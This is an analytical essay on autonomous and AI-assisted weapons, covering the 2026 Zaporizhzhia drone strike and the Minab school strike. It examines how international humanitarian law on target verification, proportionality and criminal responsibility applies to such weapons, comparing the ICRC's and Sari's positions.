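On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Officials first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India (2026), and later raised the death toll to three.

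In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, Kramer (2026) describes how Ukrainian experts and officers believe the attack worked. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, onboard software was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank, which developers had trained the software to recognise. Instead, the drone failed to clear a building beside the station, hit a wall and exploded near people trying to get away.

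#### The wreckage

Investigators who examined debris from this and other attacks in the city found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. None of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting a radio signal. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the fatal attack was unencrypted, so they could see stored terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone could recognise and attack.

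Of these findings, only the code is direct evidence that the drone could choose an object for itself, and the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of it. The missing antennas and radio silence show that nobody was steering, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. The terrain images explain how it found its way. The minicomputer is powerful enough to run recognition software, but that doesn't establish what it was running.

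Officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. But as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Everyone who examined that drone was working with one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that it used autonomous targeting. The inference from similar drones in the same city is still reasonable, because Ukraine says Russia has been testing them there since May.

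#### The choice of site

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, sees the case as an example of responsibility disappearing. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and successful prosecution looks unlikely when nobody chose the people who died. (What criminal law demands in such cases is a matter for a later section.)

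That argument is stronger for the test near Bakhmut than for this attack. The operators in Zaporizhzhia chose both a category of target and a single petrol station in a city, an area far smaller than any kill box, where civilians were almost certain to be present. No target the software could have selected on arrival would have changed that. A pump, a propane tank and a fuel lorry at a civilian petrol station are all civilian objects, and a drone that correctly identified the tank would probably have caused a bigger explosion.

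A petrol station can become a military objective, for instance if it fuels army vehicles, but no evidence of military use has emerged in this case. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the Russian tests had targeted pumps and tanks at petrol stations as well as military recruitment centres, and said they didn't know why. Unless a military purpose emerges, the main fault lies with the people who picked the site, as it would if they had used a shell or a piloted drone.

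The three victims died because the drone flew badly, and there is no evidence that its software mistook any of them for a target. The lack of an operator also mattered, though less, because a pilot watching through the camera might have steered around the building, or seen people running and turned away.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. People had chosen the location the missiles flew to, and no drone or missile searched for a target. Article 36 would call this applying force to a "where and when". The planners were wrong about what was at that location.

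The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until 2015, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). The preliminary inquiry in March found that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and appeared under its own name on online maps.

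According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), at least one American analyst spotted the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. The site kept its old label. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation describe a series of missed chances after that. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews were not compulsory, but they had become routine.

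#### What AI did

Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old label, along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing such lists. With Maven, they did much of the work in several minutes. This does not establish that an algorithm proposed or ranked the school, since people also make recommendations through the software. NDTV quotes the Pentagon as saying, about its AI in general, that it does not "autonomously select or strike targets".

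The officials' main complaint about AI is that some staff relied on it too much. Those staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. When no flag appeared, they had an apparent reason to trust the file. This is a form of automation bias, and displaying the data correctly would not have prevented it. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

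Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told reporters that it has already caught some. It is unclear whether it would have caught this one, because the analyst's note was in a separate system. Comparing the target with public maps would have been more likely to catch it. A person could have done this with a web browser, and targeting experts have suggested automating the check, according to NDTV.

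#### How many people died

The US government has not confirmed a death toll, and the published figures don't all count the same people.

| Source of the figure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | More than 150 dead, including at least 123 children |
| The Week, March 2026 | At least 175 dead, most of them children |
| Iranian officials, as reported by Fox News | 168 to 180 dead, including teachers and parents |
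| Iran's foreign ministry, as reported by Middle East Eye | 168 children |
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, as reported by Reuters | 150 students |
| NDTV | An estimated 120 children |

The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) gives it as the lower end of the total, while the foreign ministry's spokesman, quoted by Middle East Eye, spoke of 168 "little angels". Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, report the ambassador's figure of 150 students but could not confirm it. The Los Angeles Times's count is the safest to use, though only as a minimum, because it is later than most of the others and separates children from adults.

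Accounts also differ on the timing of the two hits. Some early reports put them about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions specialist who studied images for Reuters thought the strikes on the school and compound were simultaneous or nearly so. If the hits were about 40 minutes apart, investigators should also ask whether anyone looked at the result of the first before the second.

#### The state of the investigation

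The Pentagon opened a formal investigation on 13 March under a general from outside Central Command. For several months, officials have described it as nearly complete. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still under way. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that an intelligence review connected with the strike had also been delayed.

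Others have already reached their own conclusions. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* concluded that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, which makes a stray missile unlikely. Human Rights Watch said that the military's findings could not amount to a "blameless mistake". In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that this finding isn't binding but could support a later case in an international court. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and no public record shows that anyone has been removed from a post or charged.

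### Which decisions did investigators examine?

| Case | Who chose the area | Who chose the target class | What the software decided | Who was held to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | US commanders, who assigned the battery to protect ground troops | The people who programmed the missile criteria and wrote the rules of engagement | That the jet was an anti-radiation missile; the crew fired | Nobody |
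| F/A-18, 2003 | US commanders, who assigned the area to defend | The people who set the system up to engage ballistic missiles | That the jet was a ballistic missile and, after the change of mode, to fire | CNA reports no outcome |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Strike group commanders | Commanders, through the ship's air-defence orders | No known decision to fire; it failed to show the jets as friendly | The captain left the post; the Navy keeps other measures secret |
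| Bakhmut, 2024 | The people who launched the drones | The developer or the launch team; the list is unpublished | Which people and vehicles to hit | Nobody, with no known inquiry |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Russian operators, who chose the petrol station | Russian developers or operators | Reportedly, which object at the station to hit | Nobody known |
| Minab, 2026 | Central Command, which set exact coordinates | Central Command, which put naval sites high on its list | Unclear; staff used Maven to prepare the target list | Nobody publicly |

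Investigators know most about the last few minutes before a launch. They established what the crew that fired on the Tornado saw and how long it had to decide. They also timed, almost to the minute, the hesitation after Gettysburg's first missile. Investigators can interview the crews, who work for the same government as they do.

Much less is publicly known about earlier decisions. The RAF board criticised the Patriot's missile criteria, but its summary doesn't identify who chose them or explain why nobody narrowed them before the war. The Navy admitted that the IFF fault affected other ships and paid to have it fixed, but it hasn't publicly explained who knew about the fault before December 2024 or who judged that ships could safely fight with it. Each institution treated the software setting as something to repair, rather than as a matter of conduct like the crew's choice.

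The Ukrainian investigators, by contrast, could take apart the Zaporizhzhia drone but could not reach the people who chose the petrol station, who were in Russia or under its command. Their evidence is therefore most detailed about the software, which probably mattered less to the outcome than the choice of site. In the case near Bakhmut, no outsider has examined either the software or the people involved.

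The Minab investigation appears to have gone back furthest, to a note an analyst wrote seven years before the strike and to staff cuts made by the defence secretary. But it may not examine the most important decision, which was the president and the defence secretary's demand for so many strikes in one day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation, and an officer his command appoints is badly placed to judge that decision.

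## When must the legal checks on a target be made?

Staff could have checked the school in Minab before the missiles were launched, because they had its coordinates. A commander who sends a searching weapon into a kill box can't check the target beforehand, because nobody knows yet which vehicle the weapon will hit. Lawyers disagree about what the commander must verify before launch and whether software may make the remaining checks afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, and Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, state the two main positions most clearly.

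Both start from the duty of target verification in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. Anyone who plans an attack or orders one must "do everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection of the kind hospitals have, and that the Protocol doesn't otherwise forbid attacking it. The duty is also part of customary international law, so it binds countries that never ratified the Protocol, including the United States.

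The duty is to do everything feasible to check the target, so an attacker who does this and still hits a civilian lorry has not broken it. An early draft would have made attackers "ensure" that every target was a military objective, but the diplomats who negotiated the Protocol thought this unrealistic. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and commanders may consider the danger to a reconnaissance patrol or the other demands on a surveillance aircraft. Switzerland and Austria argued at the time that only high commanders could carry such a duty. According to Sari, most states now apply it to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack. In the British manual, these people range from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

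### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Attackers gather information about a possible target and assess how reliable that information is. They decide whether such an object is legally a military objective. Finally, they confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they checked, which Sari calls individuation.

This division helps show what went wrong in earlier cases. In Minab, an analyst had recorded the changes at the school, but nobody checked whether the old entry in the targeting database was still reliable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mistook it for an enemy anti-radiation missile, which would have been a lawful target.

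Individuation, or identifying each particular target, causes the most difficulty for searching weapons. Article 57 concerns "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean particular objects rather than classes. Even if every rocket launcher is a military objective, someone still has to establish that a given vehicle is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. International judges have reasoned similarly. After the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, a tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, appeal judges refused to assess the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. A kill box is also a zone, so labelling an area as one can't establish what is inside it.

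In ordinary NATO targeting, verification is not complete until forces positively identify the target, which may happen weeks after lawyers approved it from a file. Facts can change in the meantime. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit using it moves elsewhere. Danish and Norwegian forces must keep reassessing a target after it goes on an approved list.

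### How sure must the attacker be?

States don't agree on how much doubt an attacker may accept. Sari collects the following standards from military manuals and other legal sources.

| Who set the standard | How sure the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol, 1987 | Must seek more information even if the doubt is slight |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
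| United Kingdom | Must treat the target as civilian only if there is substantial doubt |
| United States | An honest belief held in good faith, not "mere speculation" |
| Israel's Supreme Court, on civilians suspected of taking part in hostilities | Well-based information, with a heavy burden on the army |

Many lawyers reject the 1987 standard because wartime intelligence is almost never complete. Sari doubts that any fixed level of certainty can work, since the level required should depend on the military advantage and on how much harm a mistake would do.

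Norway's standard is the easiest to compare with the invented error rates for the farmland. In the starting case, 64 per cent of the vehicles the software selects are launchers, so an average match would pass. With 600 look-alikes and the software that a manufacturer could advertise as 95 per cent accurate, only 16 per cent would be launchers, and an average match would fail badly. The software might give a vehicle the same score in both cases, so a force can't meet a legal standard of certainty just by setting a high confidence threshold. It also has to know what traffic is in the box.

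### The ICRC's answer: judge every possible strike before launch

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC accepts that software may do technical tasks, but holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and may not delegate that decision to "machine processes". Because an autonomous weapon needs no human input after activation, the ICRC concludes that people must make the legal judgments by the time they activate it.

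When the checks must be made depends on when an attack begins. Article 49(1) of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. That leaves open whether an attack with a loitering munition begins when someone activates it or when it dives. In the ICRC's view, each engagement of a person or object is a separate attack, and all of them begin at activation. The ICRC compares this with a 1996 agreement on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment troops lay a mine.

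Because the commander can't know what will trigger a strike, the ICRC requires the commander to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its window, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes in that time. The ICRC would call it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On the farmland, a commander who had done the calculation would expect three wrong matches, so the launch would be unlawful before the drone had found anything. The ICRC also considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander hasn't found out what else could trigger the weapon.

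Few missions could pass this test without tight restrictions, which is why the ICRC wants a treaty to limit targets, areas and times. It is especially concerned about objects whose status can change after launch. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use by the time of the strike.

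After launch, people must still do what they can to call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful, so the ICRC wants operators to be able to watch the weapon and switch it off. A self-deactivation mechanism doesn't satisfy this duty by itself. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to stop it and a slower one would also work, the commander may have to use the slower one.

### Sari's objection: there is nothing to verify yet

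Sari thinks activation is too early to complete the legal checks, because the duty to verify a target concerns the specific object the weapon will strike, and that object hasn't been identified yet. A commander can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but can't confirm that a transmitter nobody has detected is one of them. Verification therefore continues after launch, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, the software has to do part of it.

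Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones as the ICRC proposes, because a weapon that tests sensor data against a stored profile is already doing some of the information-gathering and assessment that Article 57 requires. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari adds that the ICRC's own paper calls for fresh information during an attack where feasible. Sari concludes that if the attack begins at activation, the machine has to collect that information during the flight.

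That last argument is weaker than the others, because the ICRC wants a person to supervise the weapon, and a supervisor with a data link could do much of the collecting. The main objection is also stronger in some places than in others. If a commander knows that anything in the area that could match the profile is a lawful target, it hardly matters which object the weapon finds. The CAPTOR mine, anchored in deep water where only submarines could trigger it, came close to meeting that condition. On farmland with a public road, nobody can know before launch that the vehicle the drone finds will be a launcher.

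Commanders still have heavy duties under Sari's view. If people could feasibly check a target more reliably than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal. On the invented figures for the farmland, an operator who performed as well as the sonar specialists would reduce the share of wrong targets from 36 to 16 per cent. Sari's test would therefore often require a human check where a data link is feasible. The two positions differ most when a human check would take so long that the military advantage disappears. In that case Sari, unlike the ICRC, would let a capable system do all four parts, provided it met the required certainty and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian cost.

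States negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva have not settled the question either. Their June 2026 draft calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari takes this to mean that a person must be accountable for the assessment, while the ICRC's approach would require a person to make it.

The dispute matters less with decision-support software. Wolf points out in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* that a human operator still makes the decision and can look at the particular object before anyone strikes it. A 20-second look may still not be enough to verify it.

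### How the work divides in two kinds of weapon

Sari applies the four parts to a weapon like Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, and to an image-matching weapon like the SPICE-250. The image-matching weapon is set to search for two classes of vehicle instead of receiving an assigned target.

| Part of verification | Harpy-type weapon | SPICE-type weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of signals; the weapon detects transmissions in its area | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches for possible matches |
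| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests each signal against the library | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests each object against learned features |
| Characterising the object legally | People do this for the whole class before launch | People do this for each class before launch |
| Confirming the object | The weapon does this and strikes at once | The weapon does this, chooses among several matches and tracks the chosen one until impact |

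People make the legal decision about the class in both cases, but the image-matching weapon does more to apply it. Harpy applies the decision fairly directly, while the image-matching weapon depends on how well features such as shape indicate the class. Sari warns that if the image-matching weapon could also alter its own profiles or threshold after launch, it would start to change the legal decision as well as apply it.

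Neither weapon assesses reliability as an intelligence officer would. Danish forces, for example, look for several kinds of information, preferably independent of each other, whereas Harpy has only a radio signal, which a decoy can imitate. The commander has to compensate before launch by using other intelligence about whose radars are in the area.

### Does the law rule out these weapons altogether?

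Lieblich and Benvenisti, whom Sari cites, argue that attackers have a legal duty to exercise discretion and that a machine can't exercise it for them. Moyes, who wrote the Article 36 paper on target profiles, argued in 2016 that a person must apply legal judgment to an attack on a specific military objective at a specific time. In his view, programming a machine to do this instead would abandon human agency under the law.

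Sari believes that the ICRC's reasoning also rules out all autonomous weapons. If only people may make legal determinations, and they must make them before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever comply, because nobody can confirm the particular object until after activation. The ICRC doesn't accept this conclusion. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. The states drafting rules in Geneva also assume that some autonomous weapons are lawful.

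That assumption doesn't show the stricter view is wrong, though state practice matters a good deal in international law. More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted the automatic Phalanx gun.

Sari also bases an answer on the text of Article 57, which identifies who bears the duty but doesn't specify the tools they must use. Sassòli accepts that planners can be far from an attack in time and distance if they set the machine's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them. Mauri regards the complaint that machines can't judge context as an objection to current technology, which better technology might overcome.

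The Protocol's rules on doubt pose a harder problem. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house, is not a military objective. Copeland argues that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" describe human thinking, so a state could require people to make those decisions. Sari replies that a weapon that holds fire below a set level of confidence gives effect to the presumption.

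This works only for doubt that the software can register. The ICRC describes one soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands to surrender, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Their movements might look alike in sensor data. A system could identify a soldier with high confidence and have no way to represent the possibility of surrender. Because radars can't surrender, the stricter view is much more persuasive for weapons that target people than for those that target radars.

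### Civilians enter the box an hour after launch

Suppose the commander launches the drone over the farmland at 14:00, this time with a two-hour window. At 15:00, families leaving a nearby village arrive in 30 lorries and vans that look somewhat like rocket launchers. Based on the earlier figures, the average number of wrong matches rises from 3.0 to 4.5. Some of the families also stop next to a real launcher beside the road.

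Under the ICRC's approach, an investigator would first ask what the commander knew at 14:00. If fighting was already moving towards the village, the traffic was foreseeable and the commander should have chosen a shorter window or called off the mission. The launch would have been unlawful even if the drone hit only the launcher, after the families had gone. If nobody could have foreseen the traffic, its arrival would not make the launch unlawful. The duty to cancel would then apply as soon as someone learned of the families, and an operator with a working link would have to stop the drone. If there was no link, nobody could stop it, and the investigator would ask whether the commander could have used a weapon that someone could call off.

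For Sari, verification would still be under way at 15:00. The software would have to tell the launcher from the vans and hold fire if it wasn't sure enough. If it identified the launcher correctly, the risk to the families beside it would become a question of proportionality for the first time, because until then there was no specific target. The planners had to prepare for that question before they launched the drone. If they gave the drone no way to deal with that question, they sent it to do something it couldn't do, and they are still bound by their legal duties.

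On the stricter view, the launch at 14:00 was unlawful whether or not the families arrived, because no person was going to judge the particular vehicle. An operator who approved each match could make that judgment, but the drone would then be working as a semi-autonomous weapon.

Everyone in this debate would fault a commander who sent a drone with no communications link over a road that refugees were likely to use. They would disagree if the drone could reliably recognise civilians and turn away by itself. Sari would count this ability towards meeting the commander's legal duties, while the ICRC would not accept it as a substitute for the commander's own judgment.

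### Three ways to handle proportionality

Sari argues that nobody can fully assess proportionality until the weapon has found its target, because the military advantage and the civilian harm both depend on what the target is and where it is. The same is true of the choice required by Article 57(3). When attacking any of several targets would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Sari sees three options for a weapon that selects its own target.

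The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, who decides whether the expected harm is excessive. This is the most reliable option when there is a communications link and enough time, but it would give up much of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive to armed forces.

The software could instead make the assessment itself, but almost everyone in the field agrees that current systems can't do this well. On the farmland, the drone's software would have to estimate how many people were near the launcher and how much it mattered to destroy that launcher that afternoon. The importance of destroying it depends on the state of the battle, which the drone's camera doesn't show.

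As a third option, planners could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that it never has to weigh that risk against the military advantage. This is technically easier, but it would often make the weapon useless. Proportionality covers civilian objects as well as people, so the drone might have to turn away from a launcher parked by a barn, and an enemy who understood this could park every launcher beside a barn. The drone would also need software that reliably detects people and buildings, which is a different task from recognising launchers, and it could still miss a family inside a farmhouse.

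Sari's argument leaves less room for the easiest cases, such as empty desert, where a commander may have good reason to expect no civilian harm from any strike the weapon could make. A later assessment would then add little unless the situation changed. Amoroso, whom Sari cites, accepts a calculation made at the planning stage only for preplanned missions by weapons that can't loiter, and a long search gives the situation more time to change.

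### What counts as one attack?

Lawyers also disagree about how to count attacks when a weapon or group of weapons makes several strikes. Some say an attack begins when the weapon is activated, others when it identifies or selects a target, and others when it releases force. According to Sari, Kwik thinks these different definitions of an attack cause much of the dispute about whether autonomous weapons are lawful. If every firing were a separate attack that a person had to judge, autonomous weapons would be almost impossible to use lawfully.

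Whether strikes count as one attack or several also matters for proportionality. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that the military advantage should be judged from the attack "as a whole" rather than from isolated parts of it. The ICRC is willing to consider strikes together if they belong to one concerted operation with defined limits. Its example is a group of loitering munitions that attack radars as part of a larger assault on the enemy's air-defence system.

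Suppose a force sends six drones after six launchers. If the launchers form one battery that the commander wants to silence before an advance, each strike contributes to that result, and the commander may take this into account. If the launchers are unrelated, the commander must weigh each strike separately, because being in the same kill box doesn't make the six strikes one attack. Excessive civilian harm from a strike beside a farmhouse isn't excused because the other five strikes hit open fields and harmed no civilians.

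### Why the box can't be the target

Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol also forbids attackers from bombarding several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as if they were one, when these are in a city, a village or another area with a similar concentration of civilians. Suppose three launchers stand in different streets of a town. If the commander treated a box around all three as the target, the target would include the houses between them, and a shell that hit a house would count as a success. The commander must instead direct the attack at each launcher.

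According to Crimes of War, the Protocol became the first treaty to explicitly ban this practice in 1977. Armed forces may still bombard an area that contains only military targets. The ICRC (2020) describes the prohibition as absolute and, unlike target verification, not subject to feasibility. A commander who can't aim at the three launchers separately therefore can't justify bombarding the whole neighbourhood by arguing that there was no better option.

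Searching a whole town with a weapon doesn't in itself break this rule if the weapon then strikes only the launchers. But if the target profile were so loose that the weapon attacked any large vehicle, the commander would in effect be treating the town's traffic as the target.

The general prohibition of indiscriminate attacks also applies outside populated areas. Under the ICRC's *Rule 12*, an attack is indiscriminate if nobody directs it at a specific military objective, if its weapon can't be aimed at one, or if the weapon's effects can't be limited as the law requires. The rule is customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. It applies even on a front line with few civilians, such as the one near Bakhmut where a drone maker said that everything his drones saw would be killed. Having few civilians there reduced the danger, but it didn't make everything the drones might see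 a military objective.

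## Who is responsible when the wrong target is struck?

Suppose the loitering munition over the farmland hits a timber lorry and kills the driver. Before the launch, the commander had read an estimate that about a third of the software's matches in that box would be wrong. The ICRC would call the launch unlawful. If it was, the commander's state would be responsible for it. To convict the commander of a war crime, a court would also have to establish what the commander knew and wanted.

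### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence, such as a death, if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Someone who wants a result can be guilty even if it was unlikely. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, gives the example of a soldier who activates an autonomous weapon to kill a wounded enemy. In most scholars' view, that soldier has intent even if unsure the weapon will succeed. The commander on the farmland wanted to hit rocket launchers, so a prosecutor would have to rely on what the commander knew would happen.

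ICC judges have set that standard high. In 2007, the judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted that a suspect could be guilty if he foresaw a risk and reconciled himself to it. Two years later, a different panel rejected this approach in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese militia leader, and required "virtual certainty". Greipl reports that this is now the leading view at the court. Trial judges have said virtual certainty means that the person finds it nearly impossible to foresee that the consequence will not occur.

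Whether the commander's estimate meets this standard depends on how many weapons are sent and how many look-alikes are in the box. A single drone that strikes its first match has about a one in three chance of hitting a look-alike, which is a serious risk but far from a certainty. If the commander sends enough drones to strike every match, the chance of hitting at least one look-alike rises to about 95 per cent. A court might still hesitate, because one such mission in twenty would hit none. With 600 look-alikes on a busy road, the software would pick 30 of them on average, and the chance of no wrong strike would be less than one in a trillion.

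These figures assume that the software's errors are independent. If the software misidentified only one model of refrigerated lorry, the commander could honestly have hoped that no lorry of that model was on the road that day.

Even near certainty that a strike will hit civilians may not be enough to convict a commander. The obvious charge would be intentionally directing an attack against civilians. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) reads the war crimes that concern combat as requiring direct intent. On that reading, the prosecutor would have to show that the commander meant to hit civilians. The Rome Statute has a separate crime of launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but an estimate of how many lorries will be wrongly matched doesn't show how many people will be in them. Where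 a definition is ambiguous, Article 22 requires judges to interpret it in favour of the accused.

### When recklessness is enough

Additional Protocol I requires states to prosecute anyone who "wilfully" makes civilians the object of an attack and so kills or seriously injures them. Some tribunals have read "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it without justification. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges held that negligence was not enough.

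Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, find that several international courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient for war crimes liability, though not consistently. They conclude that some strikes that governments call mistakes can be war crimes under existing law.

Under this standard, the estimate is damaging evidence because the commander knew that about one strike in three would hit the wrong vehicle and launched anyway. The best defence would be that the risk was justified, for example because the launchers were about to fire on a city and no more accurate weapon was available. The estimate would be weaker evidence for the Protocol's separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which also requires the commander to know that the civilian harm will be excessive.

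It is less clear which courts would apply the wider standard. The Yugoslav tribunal has closed, and the ICC has to follow its own statute. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox 2021) treats tribunals as only a subsidiary source of customary international law, so a government that never accepted recklessness as sufficient can dispute that the standard applies to its soldiers. A charge based on recklessness would probably have to be brought in a national court whose own law allows it.

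Recklessness can also be hard to prove against people who trust software. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication*, a notice about an earlier article by Bo, even the lower standards of intent would often not be met when people and machines select targets together, because the software changes how people perceive the risks. An operator who believes a match score may not be aware of any risk to accept, so automation bias can work as a defence.

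The same problem gives commanders a reason not to ask questions. A commander who requested the estimate and ignored it is easier to convict than one who launched the same drone over the same road without requesting it. The duty to take precautions is stricter on this point. The ICRC would count failing to find out what could trigger the weapon as a violation in itself, though violating that duty is not automatically a crime.

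### Crimes by subordinates and failures to act

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems better suited to a commander who never asked. It makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or report them for investigation. A prosecutor can prove that a commander should have known much more easily than virtual certainty.

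Article 28 applies only if somebody else has committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, and if the crew honestly believed that the drone would hit launchers, they didn't commit one either. Article 28 therefore doesn't apply to the commander on the farmland, however careless the launch was. It would apply if a programming officer deliberately added buses to the target set and the commander saw burned-out buses in the strike reports but did nothing. A defence minister or another civilian superior is harder to convict, because the prosecutor would have to show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

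Prosecutors would have a stronger case against someone who could have stopped the weapon. The Asser Institute describes Bo's example of a weapon that is set to attack tanks but targets a bus full of civilians. An operator who recognises the bus on the screen, has time to abort and lets the attack continue is no longer making a mistake. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) says that most national criminal laws treat failing to prevent harm like causing it if the person had a duty to prevent it. Additional Protocol I also obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute is less clear on them.

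Bo expects more prosecutions for failing to stop a weapon as people's role shrinks to supervision. But nobody can be guilty of failing to stop a weapon that has no data link, so if a military removes the link, courts lose the person they could most easily convict.

Prosecutors may face the more basic question of whose act the strike was. Bo cites Gaeta, who doubts that a prohibited attack caused by a system failure counts as the act of the person who launched the system. This doubt is more reasonable if the weapon attacked something outside its programmed area than if it made one of the wrong matches the commander expected. No court had ruled on this when Bo wrote in 2025, because nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software.

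### Honest mistakes and military discipline

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it negates the intent or knowledge the crime requires. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor whose argument Bo disputes, gives the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". Because the soldier meant to hit a tank, he did not intend to hit civilians. Under Article 30, a genuine belief is enough even if it is unreasonable, although judges are less likely to believe a soldier who had no grounds for it.

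Militaries can discipline their members for carelessness. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. Hathaway and Khan write that the military disciplined 16 service members but found no war crime and called the attack a "tragic accident". The penalties ranged from retraining and reprimands to removal from command.

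Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) accepts that the killings were reckless or negligent, but not that they were intentional. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch found the lack of criminal charges inexplicable and pointed out that recklessness or negligence can be criminal under US military law. So the choice between a reprimand and a court martial was partly a policy decision.

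A military force could discipline some people whom a war crimes court would acquit. It could punish an officer for lowering a confidence threshold without approval, or for launching without the required estimate, and wouldn't have to prove that the officer expected anyone to die. It could do so only if an order had required the approval or the estimate.

Discipline also depends on a military's willingness to judge its own conduct. After an American strike killed dozens of women and children at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, the unit that ordered it also assessed the civilian casualties. The Pentagon punished nobody for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A military also can't discipline a private company's engineers or the politicians who approved a target set.

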